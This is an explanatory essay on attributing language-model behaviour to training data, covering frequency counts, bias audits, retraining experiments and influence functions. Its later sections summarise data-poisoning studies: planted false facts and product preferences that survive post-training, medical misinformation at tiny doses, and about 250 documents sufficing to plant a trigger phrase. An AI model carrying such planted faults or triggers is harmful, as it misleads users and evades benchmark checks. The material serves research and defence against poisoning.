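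One of the most frequently matched sources was a pastor's blog, with more than 8,000 matches for one of its pages. That page discusses abortion, but Farid and colleagues advise against blaming it for the model's views on the subject, because the matches show only that the blog and the model use some of the same phrases.

### Counting how often facts appear

Researchers can compare many facts at once, rather than trace one answer at a time, to see whether a model does better on those that the corpus mentions more often. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted, for each trivia question, the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when the corpus contained more of these documents.

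Counting has since become possible on the complete training text of much newer models. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train Olmo 3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The indexing took 16 large computers seven days. The researchers wanted to know whether a model's judgment of how well known something is follows from that thing's exposure, their term for how often its name appears in the corpus.

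They drew 5,000 each of people, places, organisations, artworks and products at random from Wikidata, a public database. They counted how often each name and its alternatives appeared, after removing ambiguous ones such as "us" for the United States, and kept the 200 least and 200 most frequent names in each category. They asked the models to score the popularity of each from 0 to 1,000, and separately to say which of two was more popular. They used a standard statistical method to turn the pairwise choices into a ranking. For comparison, they recorded how often people had viewed the Wikipedia page for each name.

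The table gives the average rank correlation of each measure with exposure, where 1 would mean an identical order.

| Measure of popularity | All names | Rarest names | Most common names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, pairwise choices | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
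| 32B model, pairwise choices | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The correlations across all names are high in large part because the sample leaves out the middle of the range, so any measure that can separate famous names from obscure ones will do well. Within each half, the correlations are much weaker. Among the rarest names, though, the models' judgements still track exposure better than Wikipedia page views do, which suggests that the models learned some information about frequency that page views don't capture.

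Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Their correlations don't test this directly, because each one is between exposure and another measure. A direct test would also need the correlation between the models' judgements and Wikipedia page views.

A more general problem with counts is that frequency correlates with many other properties of the corpus. A famous singer's name appears often, but the corpus also contains longer articles about her, more statements that she is famous, and more copies of each fact. Any of these could produce the model's judgement. Similarly, trivia facts that many pages mention may also be easier to guess from related facts. Only an experiment that alters the counts and retrains the model can separate these explanations.

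Counts can still help rule out explanations. If a search finds a person's correct birthday on thousands of pages, the theory of Kalai and colleagues can't explain why a model gets it wrong. If several differently worded searches find neither the correct date nor the false one, the model probably guessed.

### When a model's bias differs from the counts

Studies of social bias that count the relevant words in a corpus often find that a model doesn't reproduce their proportions, or does so only approximately. The simplest hypothesis is that it would reproduce them, as in the example of the surgeons' biographies.

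Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, examined systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. When a speaker says "I have become a student", an Italian translation must use either "diventato", for a man, or "diventata", for a woman. The systems had trained on a single public dataset, so the researchers could count both forms of each word. They compared two quantities:

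prevalence = masculine count / (masculine count + feminine count)

preference = p(masculine form) / (p(masculine form) + p(feminine form))

On average, the masculine form made up 68% to 71% of the occurrences, depending on the language. If the systems had followed the counts for each word, they would always have chosen the more common form. The system the researchers studied most closely chose the more common form for 56% of the Spanish terms, 59% of the French and 57% of the Italian. When it chose a feminine form, that form was the rarer one at least 85% of the time.

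The training text may still have had an effect. The system also receives the speaker's voice, and it used the correct gender in 77% to 81% of cases for women and 91% to 94% for men. To see what it had learned from the text, the researchers blocked the audio information. Its average preference for masculine forms was then 74% to 81%, higher than their share of the training data. For example, the masculine "diventato" made up 57% of the occurrences in training, but the system gave it 85% without the audio. In one recording, the audio reversed this preference, and the system gave the feminine form 99%.

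Conti and colleagues repeated the test on systems of a different design trained on the same dataset. Without audio, these systems' average masculine preference was only 63% to 64%, slightly lower than in the data. The researchers conclude that the systems learned a general tendency towards masculine forms rather than separate proportions for each word. Counts alone also can't predict the size of a bias, since the same dataset led to a stronger skew with one design and a weaker skew with the other.

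A more striking disagreement appears in Soetan (2026), *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, which examined a language model trained on notes from a US hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and measured how each changed the probability of a hidden word compared with "White male". Soetan then checked whether the word was more or less frequent in notes about that racial group. A finding counted as a reflection of the corpus if the model and the notes differed in the same direction, and as a contradiction if they differed in opposite directions.

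Of 32 significant findings, 21 were contradictions, including 12 of the 15 that concerned Black patients. The word "requested" appeared 8.46 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 4.49 times in notes about White patients, yet the model assigned it a lower probability for Black patients. Soetan concludes that the model itself generated most of the bias, and that rebalancing the training data would probably not remove it.

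The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The audit compares only directions, so a tiny difference in the notes counts as much as a large one. "Agitated" appeared 4.62 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 4.38 times for White patients. The model gave the word a lower probability for Black patients, which reverses a difference that was close to zero. Some of the rates also appear to rest on very few words. Every non-zero rate for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76, which suggests that each occurrence added that amount. The number of findings is also uncertain, because the paper's detailed tables list only 17.

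The comparison has two deeper problems. First, ClinicalBERT started from BERT, which had already learned from a large body of general text that the audit didn't count. A bias that contradicts the hospital notes could still come from that text. Second, the audit sorted the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, but the model learned only from the words of the notes. If a note never mentions that the patient is Black, it can't teach the model to link "Black" with "requested". A fair test would count the words that appear near explicit mentions of race in all the text the model trained on.

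### Shared patterns without access to the data

Many studies of bias concern models whose training data nobody outside the company can inspect. Researchers instead look for the same pattern in web text and in the models, as Guilbeault and colleagues did with age and gender. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) does the same for a much less obvious association, between men and abstract ideas.

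Researchers took about 103,000 English words and phrases that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). They measured how masculine each term is using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that language models assign to words based on the words that appear near them in text. They subtracted the numbers for "woman" from those for "man", and did the same for four similar pairs, to get a direction from feminine to masculine. More masculine terms tended to be more abstract in all 12 models, with an average correlation of −0.17 between masculinity and concreteness. The most feminine tenth of terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the most masculine tenth.

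The researchers then used existing experiments in which people and chatbots gave their first three associations with a cue. More abstract cues led to more masculine replies, with average correlations of −0.18 for people, −0.22 for Meta's Llama 3, −0.18 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and −0.14 for a model from Mistral. Part of this may come from the scoring, because abstract cues tend to prompt abstract replies, and the embeddings rate abstract words as more masculine even when gender had no influence on the reply.

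Guilbeault and Desikan call their evidence correlational. They didn't examine the chatbots' own training text, and the embeddings are products of language models, so they give only an indirect count of what is on the web. Since people show the same pattern, the chatbots could have learned it from web pages, from human feedback in post-training, or both.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, infer a common origin from the models' outputs alone. They had 23 recent models from 10 developers write about 650,000 short stories in 10 languages. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the model to invent the rest. Other language models then read the stories and recorded 19 characteristics of each character. The researchers kept a link between two characteristics if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at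 least 2:

lift = P(second characteristic, given the first) / P(second characteristic)

If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 10% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2. The analysis produced 1,580 links, and a panel of 247 people in the UK rated how harmful each was. Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful links. All of them tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance.

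A quarter of the harmful links appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues think the models probably inherited these patterns from shared pretraining data and similar post-training methods. This is plausible because many developers draw on the same public web pages, but the overlap doesn't show whether the patterns came from pretraining or post-training. Some developers also train models on text written by other models, which could spread a stereotype without any common web source. Moreover, most of the harmful links appeared in fewer than half of the models.

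Roughly half of the harmful links that a given model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten prompt languages. For example, a link between living in the countryside and being illiterate appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that each language's stereotypes came from text in that language, which would explain the pattern. Testing this would require counting the links in each language's part of the corpus.

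For most commercial models, only the developer can do that counting, unless disclosure rules or a court give others access. Public web crawls are a poor substitute because they don't show which pages the developer filtered out, repeated or bought from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace can work for any model whose provider has the full training text, so OpenAI could have searched for the false birthday that noyb couldn't look up.

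## Retraining on altered data

Suppose OpenAI searched its training corpus and found forty pages that give the false birthday. To learn whether those pages caused the error, it could correct them, train the model again and ask the same question. If the starting weights, the order of the data and all the settings stay the same, the edited pages are the only deliberate difference between the two models. Retraining therefore gives the strongest evidence of cause. It lets researchers change how often a fact appears while leaving the rest of the text alone, which they can't do by just counting how often the fact appears.

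Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, take their definition of a cause from causal inference. Under this definition, a property of the data causes a behaviour if a controlled change to that property measurably changes the behaviour, even if the behaviour persists or has other causes.

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers often repeat only part of a run. They start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training.

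### Swapping pronouns late in training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* family of models for experiments of this kind. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens of public text in a fixed order, and the researchers published 154 checkpoints for each. They then repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7% of the run, with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones for models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, they also repeated the last 21% of the run with the same change.

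The researchers tested the models on WinoBias, which measures whether a model matches pronouns to occupations in stereotyped ways. Every retrained model gave fewer stereotyped answers than its original, and the largest model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite ones. Bias also fell on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, but scores on that test fluctuated during training, and the researchers did not determine whether the model or the test was unstable. Retraining barely changed scores on a general measure of language ability.

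The Pythia experiment shows that pronouns in the last part of training can change a model's bias. The original bias may still have come from text in the first 93% of the run, and the many feminine pronouns that followed could have overridden it. The reversal in the largest model makes this more plausible, because a corpus with hardly any masculine pronouns is itself skewed toward feminine ones.

### A general recipe

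Nadkarni and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a procedure that other researchers can follow. It requires a model with saved checkpoints, the training data in its original order, a set of test items and a way to score the answers.

1. Choose the test items on which the model shows the behaviour at a particular checkpoint, t.
2. Search the text that the model trained on between checkpoint t − 1 and checkpoint t for documents that match those items. The method of matching expresses a hypothesis about which documents matter.
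3. Alter or replace the matching documents and leave the rest of the text in place.
4. Return to checkpoint t − 1 and train on the altered text up to checkpoint t. The learning rate must follow the original schedule. The optimizer state, which includes Adam's running averages, must also be the original one.
5. Compare the new model with the original on the chosen items.

The effect is then a simple difference:

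effect = score after training on the altered text − score after training on the original text

The scores for the original and altered data should both come from repeated runs. Nadkarni and colleagues fixed the starting weights and the data order, as Ilyas and Engstrom recommend, and still got different models when they repeated the same steps on the same text. They attribute this to the way training divides its calculations among many processors. In one group of experiments, models retrained on unaltered text correctly answered only 78% to 90% of the items that the first run had answered correctly. A researcher who compared a run on altered data with the first run alone would mistake some of this noise for an effect of the data.

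### Facts and co-occurrence

The first of the three case studies concerns simple facts, such as the capital of France. Nadkarni and colleagues tested two sizes of OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on 12 types of facts, and the models had to pick the right answer from a list. A fact counted as learned at a checkpoint if the model got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint and got it right from that checkpoint until step 10,000 (for the smaller model) or step 30,000 (for the larger).

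The researchers hypothesized that a model learns a fact from documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as "France" and "Paris". They replaced these documents with unrelated ones from the next part of the corpus, nearly always of exactly the same length. In a more drastic version, they replaced every document that mentioned either name. They also moved documents with both names earlier in training to see whether the model would learn the facts sooner. Each experiment covered 500 training steps for the smaller model or 150 for the larger, at two points early in the run, with five runs per condition.

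| Change to the text | Share of documents replaced | Accuracy on the chosen facts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents with both names | 0.5–4.7% | Fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline |
| Remove documents with either name | 17.3–43.7% | Fell far enough to suppress learning completely |
| Add documents with both names | 1.3–9.9% | Rose well above the baseline, but not to 100% |

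The baseline is the accuracy a model would get by always giving the most common answer for that type of fact. If the models had learned the facts only from recent documents containing both names, removing those documents would have lowered accuracy to this baseline. The co-occurrence of the two names therefore contributes to learning the facts but doesn't fully explain it.

Removing every document with either name did stop the learning, but that result is much less informative because the removal replaced between 28% and 53% of all the tokens in the period, including a great deal of text unrelated to the facts. Accuracy on the other facts in the test hardly changed, which is some evidence against general damage. But some of those facts were ones the model had not yet learned, so accuracy on them had little room to fall.

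### Pronouns and professions

For the second case study, Nadkarni and colleagues returned to WinoBias, using sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The task is to identify which person the pronoun refers to. Bias is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that are identical except for the pronoun's gender. The researchers chose pairs in which the model got the stereotyped version right and the other wrong.

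The researchers then found the documents that mentioned these professions and changed the stereotyped pronouns to the other gender. Unlike the Pythia experiment, which changed pronouns everywhere, this one left other documents unchanged. The edits affected 4.5% to 12.1% of documents but only 0.4% to 0.7% of tokens. The gap narrowed for male and female stereotypes in both models, and more so in the smaller model, which was more biased at the start.

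The edits changed so few words that a general disturbance of training is unlikely to explain the results. But the matching was crude, because a document qualified if it contained a profession and a pronoun anywhere, even if the pronoun referred to someone else. The results for the larger model also depend on only 29 test items for male stereotypes and 18 for female ones.

### Exam questions

Many questions have no pair of names to search for. For the third case study, Nadkarni and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and from two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ. They ranked documents with BM25 and, separately, with DPR, which compares embeddings of the question and the document. They then replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question, in total between 3.5% and 21.3% of the documents in the period. The table gives average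 accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

| Questions | Model | Original text | BM25 matches removed | DPR matches removed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

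In every case, accuracy fell but stayed well above the baseline. Removing the documents that keyword search (BM25) selected always had a larger effect than removing those that DPR selected, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the BM25 documents contained roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens.

Adding matching documents raised accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, sometimes by a lot. The larger model's accuracy on SciQ questions it had not yet learned rose from 11.9% to 59.4% with the documents BM25 had found.

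Many of the matches were poor. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 assess samples of the matched documents from the smaller model's experiments on facts and exam questions. GPT-5 judged that between 10% and 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the matching method. One question was what increases when someone squeezes a party balloon (the answer is density). Its matches included a description of a home-made musical instrument played partly by squeezing a balloon.

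Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that the matched documents were not the only cause in any of the case studies. Much of the behaviour remained after they were removed, and adding them didn't guarantee that the model would learn. The remaining behaviour could come from text before the retrained period, from facts that the model pieced together across several documents, or from relevant documents that the search missed. Each of these would need a different fix. A better search could find the missed documents, but it wouldn't help if the model had already learned the association from earlier text.

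### Planting a known fault

Researchers can never be sure they have removed every relevant document from the training data, but they know exactly which documents carry a fault they added. Planted faults are therefore also useful for evaluating attribution methods.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. In one version of the corpus, 0.1% of the tokens were planted text containing false factual comparisons and one-sided comparisons of products. The researchers then post-trained the models on clean data only. The resulting assistants favoured the planted answers more than models that had never seen the planted text did, even on questions worded differently from those in training. The largest model replied that Texas was slightly smaller than California, and gave wrong areas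 for both.

In medicine, a much smaller share of altered data can matter. For a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical statements into the Pile, a public corpus that many developers have used. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that vaccine misinformation at that level increased harmful content by 4.8%. Clinicians assessed the models' text without knowing which model had produced it, and the comparison included models trained on clean data.

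NYU Langone reports that the standard public benchmarks for medical models did not detect the corrupted models. A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a model can give dangerous advice on one subject while its overall score stays the same. No one can trace a failure until someone notices it, and a developer who relied on those scores would have had no reason to look for one.

### How few documents are enough

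Stating the dose of faulty data as a percentage suggests that a larger corpus needs more faulty documents to produce the same fault. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each corpus, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt.

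The fault appeared at every model size with 250 planted documents, but at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the largest model learned the fault just as well despite training on more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues also trained a Pythia model to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. The success rate again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on, not on their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German fault. They did not test whether either fault would survive post-training.

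Planted documents this rare are hard to find by searching a corpus. In the largest model's training data, about one token in 620,000 belonged to a planted document. If the other documents were of similar length, an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding at least one planted document. The auditor would have to read about 430,000 to have an even chance.

The figure of 250 isn't a general threshold. The phrase that triggered the gibberish had no ordinary meaning for the planted documents to override, but a false birthday may have to outweigh many pages that give the right one. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model to accept a false fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 synthetic documents, and that using more helped with implausible facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a similar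 experiment with 40 false facts and Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The model's rate of belief was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and only 0.32 with 500. Both experiments used models that had already finished pretraining and may have known the true facts, so the numbers don't apply directly to false statements in pretraining data.

### When the failure doesn't resemble its source

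Planted faults also let researchers check whether a model's error resembles the text that caused it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

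The researchers continued training an open Qwen model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs for each. They then asked the resulting models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Models trained on the misleading posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text.

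Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. An investigator who searched the training text for a report of 13 arson arrests would not find the posts from which the model had learned the story.

To find out whether the number or the wording in the posts caused the error, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that varied each separately. Passages with the phrase "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers when they gave the number as 24, and in 67% when they gave it as 183. Passages that described charges instead of arrests never led to such claims, with either number. A fact-checker who looked only at the figures would have approved some of the passages that caused the error. This kind of comparison requires a separate set of training runs for every version of the text, and the case covers only one false story.

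### Costs and limits

The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights times the number of training tokens. A single run of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 on 6 trillion tokens therefore takes about 12 times as much computation as Souly and colleagues' largest run. By the earlier calculation, testing one of ten copies of a false birthday takes about 1,680 complete runs, which is infeasible at that scale. Zhang and colleagues used only about 5% of the data available for their type of model, but even they tested lower doses for only one of the four faults they studied, citing cost. Outsiders can't run these experiments on a commercial model, whatever their budget.

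Retraining for only a short period saves money but limits what researchers can conclude. Nadkarni and colleagues changed the training text for 150 steps early in a run, which showed whether the documents they changed helped the model learn a fact at that point. The following weeks of training would have repeated many of the same facts, so the experiment can't show whether removing the documents would have made any difference to a user of the finished model.

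Using small models saves money, but the effect of a fault can change with size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences for one company over another in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. Before post-training, the planted preference was about equally strong at every size. Afterward, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and a model with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. Testing only the smallest model would have exaggerated how much of the fault reaches users. Researchers can study post-training separately more cheaply, for instance by swapping fine-tuning sets between models.

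Deleting a document removes everything in it, not just the suspect statement. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to trivia questions and also trained a model without the documents for some of those questions, which meant discarding 30% of the corpus. A model could do worse after such a cut simply because it has lost text on many subjects.

Tian and Rizoiu showed how large such side effects can be when researchers add text. After they trained a model on false statements about capital cities, its MMLU score fell by 4.39 percentage points. A model trained on true statements in the same format lost almost as much, and the two scores differed by only 0.31 points. Without that comparison, researchers would have attributed the loss to the false statements, although most of it came from the extra training.

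Training the existing model a little further on correct statements would take less compute than pretraining it again without the false ones. Tian and Rizoiu tried this on models that had learned false capitals in place of true ones. When asked directly, the corrected models favored the right capital at least 96% of the time. The researchers then tested them in a game where a fixed rule picks a capital from eight cities based on the model's yes-or-no answers. The rule picked correctly only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance, compared with 88.4% for models that had received the same correction but had never learned the false capitals. The gap was much smaller when the original training data had included true statements alongside the false ones, so the result may depend on how the model first learned the error.

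An investigator also has to decide which documents to change before retraining. Repeatedly splitting the corpus in half at random would not help find scattered documents. If 250 of them caused a fault, each half would contain about 125. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, so a model trained on either half might or might not show the fault, and neither result would narrow the search. Dividing the corpus by source, date or subject works better if the faulty documents share that feature, but choosing the feature requires a guess about the cause.

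## Estimating influence from gradients

An investigator who can retrain a model only a few times must choose which documents to test. An influence function estimates each document's leave-one-out effect from gradients, using only the finished model. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s for small models and small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks. If its estimates were accurate for language models, an investigator could score every page in a corpus and retrain only to check the highest-scoring ones.

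### Deriving the formula

Let θ* be the trained weights, and suppose that they minimise the average loss over n training examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ)

1. Give one example, z, an extra weight of ε. The new best weights, θ_ε, minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as removing it.
2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.
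3. Write Δ for the change in the weights, θ_ε − θ*, and replace each gradient with its straight-line approximation near θ*. This gives ∇R(θ*) + HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ*) + (a term in ε × Δ) ≈ 0, where H is the Hessian of the average loss.
4. The first term is zero because θ* minimises R. The last is the product of two small quantities, so drop it.
5. What remains is HΔ ≈ −ε ∇L(z, θ*). Multiplying by the inverse of H gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

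With ε = −1/n, the estimate for removing the example is

change in weights ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

For any measured behaviour f, such as the probability of a false birthday, multiplying by the gradient of f gives

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The estimated influence is large when the example and the behaviour depend on the same weights. The factor H⁻¹ accounts for the other examples. If they strongly constrain a weight, removing one example barely changes it.

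The sign of an influence estimate often causes confusion. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to a training example, so removing the example has the opposite effect. They measure the effect on test loss, so a helpful example has a negative influence. Studies of language models often measure the log-probability of an output instead, so a positive influence means that the example makes that output more likely.

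The derivation relies on four assumptions:

- The trained weights are exactly at a minimum of the average loss.
- The loss has second derivatives.
- The loss is strictly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang also assume that H has an inverse.
- Removing the example changes the weights so little that the straight-line approximation holds.

### A case by hand

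Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and trains on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², so the average loss is lowest at the mean, 4. At that point the gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The average loss has a second derivative of 1, so H = 1. For removing 10, the formula gives

change in θ ≈ ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

The predicted estimate is 2.5, but the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The error comes from the term dropped in step 4. Removing 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, and dividing −1.5 by the remaining ¾ gives the correct change of −2.

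With n numbers, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, so the error is negligible for one document in a billion. The error can be large for groups, because the formula adds up the scores of their members. For the ten copies of a false birthday, the scores add up to about 0.007 (ten times the slope of 1 − 0.5^k at k = 10), while the group effect is 0.999.

Where the assumptions hold, the method can find the cause of a failure. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the data. Three of the remaining four had returned. The model misjudged many children in the test data. For its prediction about one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's weights had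 not revealed the problem, because 14 of its 127 inputs had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

### Why large models break the assumptions

A neural network usually has many sets of weights that fit its data equally well. Suppose the estimate in the example above is the sum of two weights, a + b. The pairs (4, 0) and (1, 3) fit equally well, and once 10 is removed, all pairs that add up to 2 fit equally well. The Hessian is a two-by-two matrix in which every entry is 1. It is singular, meaning it has no inverse, because raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

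Researchers usually use damping, which adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. The inverse then exists, but the estimate depends on λ. Here the predicted change in a + b becomes −3/(2 + λ), which is about −1.5 for λ = 0.001 but only −1 for λ = 1.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested influence estimates on a network that classified iris flowers by species and was small enough for them to calculate its whole Hessian. They trained it once with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss more convex, and once without. With the penalty, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining. Without it, the Hessian was singular and the correlation fell to 0.508, even with damping. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they increased the network's width from 8 to 50 units, which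 is still far narrower than language models, whose widths are in the thousands.

Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient that step 4 sets to zero isn't zero. If an investigator continues training the finished model without one document, much of the change in the model will come from the extra training rather than the missing document.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined what the estimates predict. They deleted training examples one at a time and compared the estimates with three results. In a cold start, they retrained from the original starting weights. In a warm start, they continued training from the trained weights. For the third result, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), they also started from the trained weights, but adjusted the model to fit one example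 less well while penalising changes to its other predictions and to its weights. The table gives the correlation of the influence estimates with each result for networks that recognise handwritten digits.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
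| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples per network, so the low correlations are imprecise, but they clearly differ from those in the last column. They found the same pattern in a small language model, where stopping training early contributed most to the mismatch with retraining.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give accurate estimates, but not of what people usually want to know, which is how a model would differ if it had been trained without certain data. If a model gives a false birthday, for example, the estimate describes how the finished model would shift if its developer adjusted it to predict one page slightly less well and otherwise kept its predictions the same. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It does not show whether leaving out the page would have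 prevented the error.

### The cost of storing and comparing gradients

Even if the formula were exact, it would be hard to use at scale. For a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, one document's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes, and the gradients of a billion documents would take up 16 exabytes. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or 64 billion billion entries.

Researchers can avoid storing the gradients by calculating H⁻¹∇f once for each question and then working through the documents one by one. But Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that calculating a gradient for every passage in the corpus takes as much computation as pretraining. An investigator who handled questions separately would have to repeat that computation for each one.

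Chang and colleagues note that practical methods score a document by multiplying its gradient by the gradient of the behaviour. The methods differ in how they simplify the Hessian, the gradients or the history of training.

### Simplifying the Hessian

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has M × P weights, so its part of the Hessian has (M × P)² entries. EK-FAC approximates this part with two much smaller tables, one recording how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. If M and P are both 4,096, the tables have about 34 million entries instead of 280 trillion. The tables define a set of directions in which the weights can move. EK-FAC then measures the curvature along each direction, which adds 17 million numbers.

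The method ignores interactions between layers and assumes that a layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. Grosse and colleagues, who applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights, also treated the attention weights as fixed. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between words, so they could have missed influence that passes through it. On a model with 810 million weights, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as an older and much slower method. Grosse and colleagues didn't compare EK-FAC with retraining, which would have taken too much computation.

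They still had to limit the number of passages. For some questions they scored only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer, which misses any passage related only by meaning. Otherwise they processed many questions together, so they had to calculate each passage's gradient only once. This let them scan at least 10 million passages without a keyword filter, still only a fraction of the corpus.

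### Shortening the gradients

A random projection multiplies each gradient by a fixed table of random numbers to produce a much shorter list. Multiplying two short lists gives roughly the same result as multiplying the full gradients. TRAK, a method from 2023, uses this approximation. Researchers can store the short lists and reuse them for every later question. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2025) used a form of projection that takes less computation for language models, with the aim of crediting the people who supply training data.

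Projection adds random error. When each gradient is reduced to 65,536 numbers, two unrelated gradients will typically have a similarity of about 0.004, positive or negative, on a scale where 1 means an identical direction. But among 365 million documents, the largest error would be about 0.02 if the errors were independent. A page whose true similarity was below that could be hard to distinguish from unrelated pages.

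Chang and colleagues found that TRAK became much worse at finding sentences that state a given fact when it had to search more candidates. They measured this with mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first. With 300 wrong candidates per fact, their version of TRAK scored 0.401, similar to the published result. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, it scored 0.001. They attribute the failure mainly to the function whose gradient TRAK uses and to the lack of correction for gradient length.

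Their own method, TrackStar, works in five steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on a passage and divide each entry by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already recorded.
2. Project the result down to 65,536 numbers.
3. Reduce the components that many passages or many test questions have in common, such as those that reflect the format of the questions.
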